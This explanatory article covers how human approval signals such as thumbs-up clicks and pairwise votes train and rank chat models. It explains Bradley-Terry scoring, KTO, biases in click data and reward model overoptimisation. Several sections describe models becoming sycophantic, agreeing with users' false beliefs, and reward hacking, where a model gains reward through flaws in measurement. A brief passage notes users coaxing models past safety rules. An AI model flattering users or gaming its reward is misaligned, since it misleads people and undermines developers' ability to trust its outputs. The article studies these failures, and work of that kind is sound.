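# Can thumbs-up feedback make an AI model seem stronger than its benchmark scores? The evidence on optimising for human preference

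## What does it mean for a model to seem stronger than its benchmark scores?

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which a company has trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. People judge such models in two broad ways. They can run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software scores automatically, usually against known correct answers. Or they can show its answers to people and count how often people like them. The two methods usually give similar results, but a model seems stronger than its benchmark scores when it does much better with people than on the tasks.

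The mismatch matters because companies use human approval to train their models as well as to judge them. A model trained to win approval will usually win more of it, but its answers may not have improved.

### From raw text to a chat model

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer collects a vast body of text and adjusts the model to predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Meta pre-trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). The resulting model holds a lot of information but is awkward to use. For example, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a pre-trained Llama model that was given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W.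 Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar year 2009.

Post-training is everything the developer does after that to turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, completed the same prompt with two sentences giving Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, so a benchmark based only on the name would score them equally, though hardly anyone would prefer the first.

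Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An automatic check can score a maths solution or a piece of code, but not a condolence letter or advice about a job offer. For those, developers use a reward model, a second model trained to predict human approval. Companies combine several such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things its signals try to capture, and says their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

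A reward model learns from records of approval, which come in two forms. In pairwise feedback, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Paid annotators following written guidelines produce much of this data, and some products occasionally ask their users to choose too. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the other, not correct, and that sometimes both are wrong.

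Users give yes-or-no feedback on a single answer by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by leaving a heart. This feedback is attractive because it comes from the person who asked the question, but it is rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand.

### Turning choices into scores

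To get from a pile of pairwise choices to a single number, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A and B have equal scores, people should prefer A in 50% of comparisons. If A's score is 0.4 higher, exp(−0.4) is about 0.67 and 1 divided by 1.67 is about 0.60, so A's win rate against B should be about 60%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the win rate. To fit the model, a researcher looks for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

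Reward model training and public rankings use the same formula. In training, it compares two answers, and the reward model learns to produce their scores. In public rankings, it compares whole chat models. A company that trains on pairwise choices is therefore training its model for something very close to what a vote-based ranking measures, and this should help the model's ranking.

Published rankings rescale the scores to look like chess ratings, so their points cannot go straight into the formula. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes the rescaling as purely cosmetic. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ranks models that carry out data analysis, uses a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the 0.4 from the example is about 69 points. The top model, Claude Opus 5, led the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol,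 by 133 points, which means odds of about 2.15 to one and a win rate of 68%. A lead that looks large on a chart can therefore still mean that people prefer the other model's answer nearly a third of the time.

A single score for each model also averages over people who want different things. Sun and colleagues let voters tick a reason for their choice, and when they refitted the ranking using only the votes where someone had ticked "More accurate", GPT-5.6 Sol came first. Claude Opus 5 led on completeness and charts. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which weighted its ranking of 28 models to match census data from the United States and Britain, found that preferences differed substantially between demographic groups.

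### Three yardsticks

Benchmark designers settle the right answers beforehand, so a confident tone doesn't raise a model's score on a multiple-choice chemistry question. But a benchmark covers only what its designers could score. Sun and colleagues note that two data analyses can both reach sound conclusions and still differ widely in clarity and practical use, and that tests comparing outputs with preset targets do not directly measure that difference. Scores also vary between runs of the same model, and some benchmarks vary more than others. Lambert cites a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.2 on MMLU, a broader knowledge test. A report that a score "did not move" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of benchmark was used.

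When people vote between answers, they choose what to ask. On Arena, the best-known public voting site (formerly Chatbot Arena, later LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote and counts only blind votes towards the rankings. Blind voting removes the influence of a famous brand, but people often ask questions because they do not know the answer. This leaves them badly placed to notice an error, and the vote does not record whether they checked.

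Companies also measure how people behave in the product itself. The standard tool is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Random assignment matters because users who seek out a new model may be unusually keen on it. When assignment is random, any difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the model. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Han and colleagues compared three models this way, with at least a million prompts for each. Samples this large are useful because reactions are rare. If users put a heart on one message in a thousand, a million prompts bring in about a thousand hearts.

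These product metrics don't record whether the answer was right. A user who leaves content with a wrong dosage or a bad line of code counts as a success, and is unlikely to go back and change the thumbs-up once the mistake causes problems. Also, only a minority of users rate answers.

### The gap and what could cause it

The preference-benchmark gap is the difference between how strong a model looks by human approval and how strong it looks by benchmark scores. The two have no common unit, so subtracting a benchmark percentage from a win rate gives no meaningful number. Instead, researchers compare a model's place in two rankings, or compare one model before and after a round of training. Lambert quotes an example of the second comparison from an early release of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. After its developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chat model on pairwise choices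 without a separate reward model, human preference scores rose and benchmark scores fell.

Benchmark scores and human ratings usually rise together, so gaps between them stand out. Across seven models, *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between benchmark scores and users' overall satisfaction, and suggested that the remainder might reflect a difference between the qualities users prioritise and those benchmarks emphasise. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) found a correlation of 0.86 between scores on a set of exams and human ratings of answers in Estonian. Yet Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small open model from Google, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in those human ratings, which surprised the researchers. Both studies are small (the Estonian one used 47 questions), and even with a high correlation across a handful of models, one model's human ratings can be well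 above or below what its benchmark scores would predict.

Suppose people prefer model B to model A 60% of the time, but both get the same score on a benchmark of maths and science questions. There could be several quite different explanations.

B may be better at something the benchmark does not test. It may work out what a user meant by a vague request, or explain a correct result in a way a beginner can follow. In that case the voters are right and the benchmark is too narrow.

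Or B's answers may have a more attractive style, being longer and warmer, with headings and bullet points. Lambert observes that longer answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. Reward models can exaggerate such preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's and found that the reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did. Style is hard to separate from quality, though, and much of the evidence won't separate them clearly. A well-placed table may be what makes an answer usable, and Lambert argues at length against treating style as superficial.

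B may also be more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with, flatters or validates users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models favoured agreeable answers at about the same rate as people did, so the fault does not lie only in the reward model. The best-known case of sycophancy is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI began to withdraw within days of its release.

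A more worrying possibility is that B makes as many mistakes as A, but B's are harder to spot. A voter who would catch a mistake in a clumsy answer can miss it in one with a tidy derivation and a calm tone. Both answers would score as wrong on the benchmark, but the voter would accept B's.

When training produces gains of this kind, researchers call it reward hacking, which means raising the reward through a flaw in how it is measured, without doing the intended task better. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever earned the score. The flaw sometimes has nothing to do with human taste. Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model gave them extra points.

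The last possible explanation is selective publication. Arena lets companies test unreleased variants under codenames, and a variant's score joins the public ranking only if the company releases the model and it meets the site's policy. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and chance typically moves each score by about ten points in either direction. The highest score will on average be about fifteen points too high, and if the company publishes that same score, the ranking will include the inflated figure. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) restricts the ranking to models that are generally available to the public, which addresses a different problem that arose when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick other than the one it released. Companies can also be selective with benchmarks, because they choose the prompts and settings for the scores they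 announce. The gap between a model's Arena and benchmark results can therefore shrink or grow before any outsider has examined the model.

These causes can operate together, and the size of the gap doesn't show which of them produced it. B could have a 60% win rate and an unchanged benchmark score because it became more helpful or because it became better at flattering users. Distinguishing between these explanations requires more evidence, such as an expert check of the answers that won.

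Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues selected 37 comparisons in which three AI judges agreed that one report had the better charts and the other was more correct. Human voters chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37 (40.5%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, so the voters may have had no preference between the two. The AI judges chose the more correct report about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, but they had also supplied the verdicts on correctness, which partly explains their higher rate. And a user who wanted to see the shape of the data quickly may have had a good reason to choose the report with better charts.

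## How does a thumbs-up become a training signal, and what does it measure?

Suppose someone asks Meta's assistant for help with a wedding speech, likes the draft and reacts to it with a heart. The system that Han and colleagues built records that answer as a 1 and every answer without a heart as a 0. A 0 can mean that the user hated the answer, or that they found it fine and moved on. Thumbs buttons are a little more informative because a thumbs-down is a deliberate complaint, but a company that relies on them learns nothing from unrated answers.

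### From click to reward

The company then trains a classifier to predict the label. Each of Han and colleagues' million examples held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer and the 1 or 0. They started from a small version of Llama 3 and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, u. A logistic function turns u into a probability:

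p = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss, averaged over all examples:

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Here s is the label, so only one of the two terms counts for each example. If the classifier gave an answer a 0.2 chance of a heart and the user left one, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. If the user didn't leave one, the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The average loss is lowest when p matches the share of similar cases in which people clicked. The classifier therefore estimates how often people click, given its full input, including the conversation before the answer.

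Hearts are so rare that a classifier could get a low loss by predicting almost zero every time. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearted answers in the training data to 10%. This inflates the predicted probabilities. If the true rate is 0.1%, an uncorrected output of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of a heart of about 0.9%. But the next step depends on the order of the answers, which stays the same.

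In that step the chat model writes four answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the chat model trains on the highest-scoring one. The heart classifier is one of three reward models, each with its own set of prompts. The other two cover helpfulness and safety, and Han and colleagues trained them on annotators' pairwise choices. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the run. People seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the heart classifier gives low scores even to correct refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, and the safety reward is partly there to correct the problem.

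Clicks carry some information about satisfaction. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the rate of heart reactions went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down, though these are only correlations.

### Why clicks are harder to learn from than pairs

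In the Bradley-Terry formula, anything about the prompt that raises both answers' scores equally cancels out, but a click classifier scores each answer separately, so these effects remain. If users put hearts on 1 in 200 messages about relationships and 1 in 2,000 messages about spreadsheets, for example, the classifier can reduce its loss a good deal by recognising the subject, without learning anything about what makes an answer good.

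Given one answer with a heart and one without, Han and colleagues' classifier scores the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But the two answers generally come from different conversations, so an unknown part of that accuracy comes from detecting the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by training without pairs. They took a public dataset of pairwise choices from Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 otherwise. A classifier trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than a standard pairwise reward model, and the difference became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. But the random draw made the task easier than learning from real thumbs-up data, because every prompt was equally likely to supply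 a 1 or a 0, so the classifier could not use a prompt's subject to predict the label.

The same condition turns up in a proof by Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. Let a be the score of a chosen answer and b the score of a rejected one. The pairwise loss is log(1 + exp(b − a)). The yes-or-no losses for the two answers add up to

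log(1 + exp(b − a) + exp(−a) + exp(b))

The two extra terms are always positive, so the yes-or-no loss is always larger than the pairwise loss. Reducing it lowers an upper bound on the pairwise loss, which helps explain why training on single labels works. But the argument assumes that the liked and disliked answers come from the same mix of prompts. If a model writes well and codes badly, its thumbs-up will come mostly from writing and its thumbs-down mostly from code. Jung and colleagues correct for this by estimating, from the prompt alone, how likely an example is to have received a thumbs-up. They then give more weight to thumbs-down examples for which that likelihood is higher.

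### Training directly on yes-or-no labels

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the labels. The best-known method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, comes from *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and is based on the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more heavily than gains.

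KTO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y, it defines

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If training has doubled the probability of an answer, r is log 2, or about 0.69. The reference point, z, is the average of r over the answers the current model would write itself (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models). Each example then has a value, where σ is the logistic function from before:

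v = λ_D σ(β(r − z)) if the label is desirable

v = λ_U σ(β(z − r)) if the label is undesirable

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the label. Training therefore pushes r above z for liked answers and below it for disliked ones. If the model bluntly raises the probability of liked answers, z also rises and the gain disappears. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what specifically made an answer desirable.

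A larger β makes the curve flatten sooner. The two λs compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, the recommended weight on each thumbs-up is ten to fifteen times the weight on each thumbs-down.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one, whereas KTO needs only one answer and one label. KTO's value curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an example whose reward (r) is far from the reference point (z) hardly affects training. This helps when a user has hit the wrong button, but the model may also ignore examples that are hard but correct. When people disagree about two answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the one the majority prefers, while DPO can favour the minority's. Following the majority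 reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't help if most people like the same wrong answer.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On one of them, Zephyr, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, from 40.0 to 53.5. Training on yes-or-no labels evidently doesn't have to lower benchmark scores. However, most of the data came from pairwise datasets, with the preferred answer relabelled as desirable and the other as undesirable. Every answer therefore had a label, whereas users of a product leave most answers unrated.

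### Who clicks

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 of the assistant's answers, or 0.6% of turns. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers having little motivation to interrupt their work.

Some people give thumbs feedback far more often than others. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 92 said, from memory, that they gave it most times they used ChatGPT and 23 said every time. These habitual raters must supply a disproportionate share of the labels. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025), which used thumbs data from Copilot to study which work activities AI does well, raises the worry that people doing some tasks may rate more harshly than people doing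 others. It supplemented the thumbs data with a language model's judgements of whether each task was completed.

Suppose an assistant satisfies users 90% of the time, but only 0.5% of satisfied users rate an answer, against 3% of dissatisfied ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the company gets 45 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 60%. If an update then makes the assistant chattier and satisfied users click twice as often, approval rises to 75%, though no more users are satisfied. An A/B test wouldn't catch this, because the new model can change which users click even when the two groups start out alike.

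### When they click

Meta ran into several of these problems with the AI characters that people can chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict five kinds of user behaviour, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes. The thumbs-up predictions were largely consistent with their main reward model, trained on annotators' choices, but they judged the thumbs-up predictor unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

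**Delayed feedback.** Users often give no reaction to an early clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The question may have made the answer good, but it gets no credit. A predictor trained on this data scores long answers above questions, so training a model on the predictor rewards guessing what the user meant instead of asking.

Thumbs-up data can have an **ending bias**, because people tend to click as they leave, when the conversation is full of thanks and good wishes. Nie and colleagues say this reproduces the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. In Han and colleagues' training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. A predictor can't easily distinguish clicks for a warm farewell from clicks for a finished job, and a model can produce a farewell much more easily than it can finish the job.

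The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. As with the spreadsheets, the predictor can base its score on the type of use instead of the quality of the answer. Any step that compares scores across prompts, such as keeping only answers above some threshold, will then favour the uses where people react more positively. The chat model may also pick up the style of those uses and apply it where it doesn't fit.

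The thumbs-up predictors relied too much on how pleased the user already seemed and too little on the latest answer. When a chat model writes several answers to the same message, they all share the same earlier conversation, so a predictor that relies on it is poor at telling them apart. In the training data, a weak answer late in a conversation can also get a thumbs-up because the user liked the earlier answers.

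Nie and colleagues describe each bias in a sentence or two and give no measurements, so it is hard to know which is most harmful. They kept the thumbs-up score only as an extra signal for ranking candidate answers when assembling training examples.

### What people type instead

Most users who have an opinion about an answer never touch a button, but many of them express it in their next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 300 conversations from a public log of people chatting with 25 models. After removing offensive and non-English ones, they found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. There were 101 instances:

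| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and corrected it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without correcting it | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

Complaints outnumbered praise by ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find this unsurprising, since correcting the model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it won't. Nam and colleagues' automatic analysis of the Google logs found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. A company that trains only on hearts or thumbs-up doesn't use these complaints, which often explain what was wrong.

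However, typed feedback is hard to collect reliably. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to find it, and only 43% of what the model flagged matched their own reading. They still trained three models on the positive examples it extracted, and an annotator preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The originals had only been pre-trained, so almost any examples of decent chat answers might have helped.

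Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reported less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They compared the same log, which comes from the Arena voting site, with WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to GPT models. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the Arena conversations, they found many users trying to talk a model out of its safety rules and praising it to keep it going, but in WildChat praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests. Whether praise rewards good work or misbehaviour can therefore depend on the site.

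They also ran KTO on this feedback, which is a harsher test than relabelled pairs. On WildBench, where GPT-4 scores answers to difficult real requests, the chat model Vicuna-7B fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the Arena feedback and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. Mistral-7B, which started far lower at −19.0, barely changed with the Arena feedback but rose to 11.7 with WildChat. Real feedback can evidently improve a weak model substantially while making a stronger one slightly worse.

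### Could the user tell?

A click also doesn't show whether the person could check the answer. Nam and colleagues warn that a developer may be satisfied with an answer that is "plausible but subtly incorrect". Few studies compare users' ratings with checked correctness, and the closest ones use rating scales instead of thumbs.

In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students rated AI feedback on their solutions to physics problems. Two expert raters checked all 64 pieces of feedback and found 51 correct. The students gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 for correctness, and only two mentioned an error in their comments. On one problem, students who had received correct feedback rated it 4.3 on average and those who had received incorrect feedback rated it 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. Only nine students had received incorrect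 feedback on that problem, so the study could have missed a real difference, but most of the nine didn't feel misled.

*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) found that the more correct participants believed an answer was, the more satisfied they were with it (a correlation of 0.63). But the flaws that the researchers had deliberately varied had no statistically significant effect on those beliefs. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer.

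The largest study of real thumbs ratings supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to analyse more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. The share of thumbs-up was above average where the text showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief because of the assistant. It was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that went against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. The classifier makes mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate answer. But the pattern would make sense if people mark an assistant down for the harm they notice, because it is hard to notice that one of your own beliefs is false.

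## Why can approval rise while correctness stands still or falls?

People often can't tell when an answer is wrong, so any record of their approval will include some mistakes that they liked. If those mistakes had nothing in common, they would mostly slow training down. The trouble starts when they share a trait, such as agreeing with the user, because training can then make that trait more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

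### How training shifts a model's answers

A chat model trained for reward alone could drift a long way from sensible writing. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which here means the model as it stood before this stage of training. For each prompt, the aim is to find the answer probabilities that maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the base model, and β is the optimisation pressure (unrelated to the β in KTO). When β is large, the penalty for drifting from the base model is small, so the objective depends mostly on reward.

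The solution has a simple form. Each answer's base probability gets multiplied by exp(βr), where r is its reward, and then divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1:

new probability = base probability × exp(βr) / Z

Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's answers. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows the direction in which training pushes the model. How much an answer's probability changes depends only on its reward, regardless of why it earned that reward.

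Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The base model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%. Agreement earns a reward of 1.0 and correction earns 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference means raters have a fairly mild preference for the agreeing answer, choosing it about 62% of the time.

The difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β). The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. At β = 2 they become 0.43 × 2.72 = 1.17, which is a 54% chance of agreement. At β = 4 they become 0.43 × 7.39 = 3.17, which is a 76% chance.

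| Optimisation pressure | Agrees with the error | Mean reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30% | 0.65 | 70% |
| β = 2 | 54% | 0.77 | 46% |
| β = 4 | 76% | 0.88 | 24% |

In a side-by-side test, raters would prefer the β = 4 model to the base model about 56% of the time, although it is right only a third as often. A benchmark whose questions state no belief would not detect the change, because the model would have nothing to agree with. Even a check on real conversations might show little, since overall accuracy would fall by only 2.3 percentage points if one conversation in twenty contained such a belief.

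### Which traits become more common

Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers any trait, not only agreement. Let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

A trait becomes more common exactly when its covariance with exp(βr) over the base model's answers is positive, meaning that answers with the trait tend to have larger weights. In the muscle example at β = 2, dividing the covariance of 0.98 by Z, which is 4.12, gives 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%.

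The trait can also be correctness. Accuracy falls if correct answers tend to have smaller weights, and stays the same if the covariance between correctness and weight is zero. Suppose raters reward only a warm tone, and the base model's warm answers are right as often as its cool ones. Training will then make the answers warmer and raise approval without changing accuracy.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is roughly β × Cov(g, r). A yes-or-no trait then becomes more common if answers that have it earn a higher mean reward than answers that don't.

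This mean-gap condition can fail under stronger pressure, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement always earns 1, while corrections usually earn 0 but occasionally earn much more. If one correction in ten earns 3 and the rest earn 0, agreement has the higher mean (1 against 0.3) and becomes more common at β = 0.5. At β = 2, the few high-reward corrections outweigh it, and agreement becomes less common. The reverse can also happen, with a few very flattering answers outweighing many decent corrections.

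### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also apply pressure through best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, as Han and colleagues did with four. For this method, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is an answer's reward quantile, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. With N = 4, selection makes an answer at the top about four times as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely, and one at the median half as likely.

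U depends only on rank, so the size of a reward difference doesn't matter here. In the muscle example, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer if at least one of the four agrees, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. That probability would be the same if agreement scored only 0.01 higher than correction. With that difference, exponential reweighting at β = 4 would raise agreement only from 30% to 31%. Real scores vary within each group of answers, which would weaken the effect of such a tiny difference, but a bias can still matter under selection without being large.

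### How raters' bias enters the reward

Optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward. In pairwise data, this bias comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues define the bias, B, as the average of log(p / (1 − p)) over mixed pairs, where p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair.

They then prove that if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the mean reward gap between agreement and correction is positive exactly when B is. Their proof shows that the two are equal. If raters prefer agreement 62% of the time in every mixed pair, B is about 0.5, and so is the reward gap. This reward model has learned raters' preferences without error, so more data from the same raters wouldn't remove the gap.

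Real choices never fit the formula perfectly. A further theorem allows for this:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

ε is the reward model's average error in predicting p on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities involved, true and predicted, must lie between δ and 1 − δ. With B = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, the gap is at least 0.375. If the average error is 0.1, the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing.

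How often agreement wins isn't enough to determine the bias. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are such crude flattery that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, but B is about −0.09, so the reward model favours correction on average.

These theorems are about pairs, but similar reasoning applies to clicks. With enough data, a click classifier's score approaches the log-odds of a click. If users put a heart on 2 in 1,000 agreeing answers and 1 in 1,000 corrections, agreeing answers will score about 0.69 higher than corrections. The gap depends on the ratio between the two rates, so it doesn't shrink when hearts are rare.

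Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this bias. Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the prompt writer's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues argue that if shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with every thumbs-up. They did not test this conjecture.

### Does reward really favour agreement?

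Shapira and colleagues tested how often the reward gap is positive. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to correct the user. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

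Correction had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreement did on roughly 30% to 40% of them. That share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. The measurement is imperfect because the two sets of instructions produce different tones as well as different verdicts, and a reward model may score a response higher for its encouraging tone. A few prompts, such as one about the model's favourite colour, also have no right answer.

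Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on another model's ordinary answers. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward had favoured it and less common on the rest. Some match was likely because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but the result does show that a gap measured on staged answers carried over to ordinary ones. The second model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it, though this is a single pair of models.

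### Training too hard against an imperfect reward

Reward models make their own mistakes in predicting what raters prefer, and training can exploit these too. Researchers usually explain this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in monetary policy in 1975.

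Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then optimised a chat model against the proxies.

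The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a captures the early gain and b the later loss. In the best-of-N case, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data made the decline gentler. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't give a better gold score for the same amount of drift.

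Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to unusual answers. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which was true of its training data, but optimisation then produces answers so long that it is no longer true. Random noise alone need not cause a fall. If a proxy's score were true quality plus random noise, and both followed a normal distribution, quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. With equal amounts of noise and true variation, half of each gain in the score would be real.

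Exponential reweighting can produce the same rise and fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third has the highest reward because an irrelevant feature raises its score. If the base model produces the answers 60%, 39% and 1% of the time, average quality starts at 0.78 and reaches 0.88 at β = 30, as the best answer replaces the second. At β = 300, most outputs are the third answer, and average quality falls to 0.46. Mean reward rises throughout, from 0.57 to 0.62 to 0.64.

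In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model stands in for human raters, so raters would like an over-optimised model less. A company would probably catch this with an A/B test that counted thumbs-up. In the muscle example, by contrast, raters like the model more as it gets worse, so the results of the same test would support releasing it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this mismatch between what people choose and what they actually want.

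### What later work has added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve with methods like direct preference optimisation, even after correcting for answer length.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-N the true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the top-scoring answer out of a thousand is often one that the reward model overrates.

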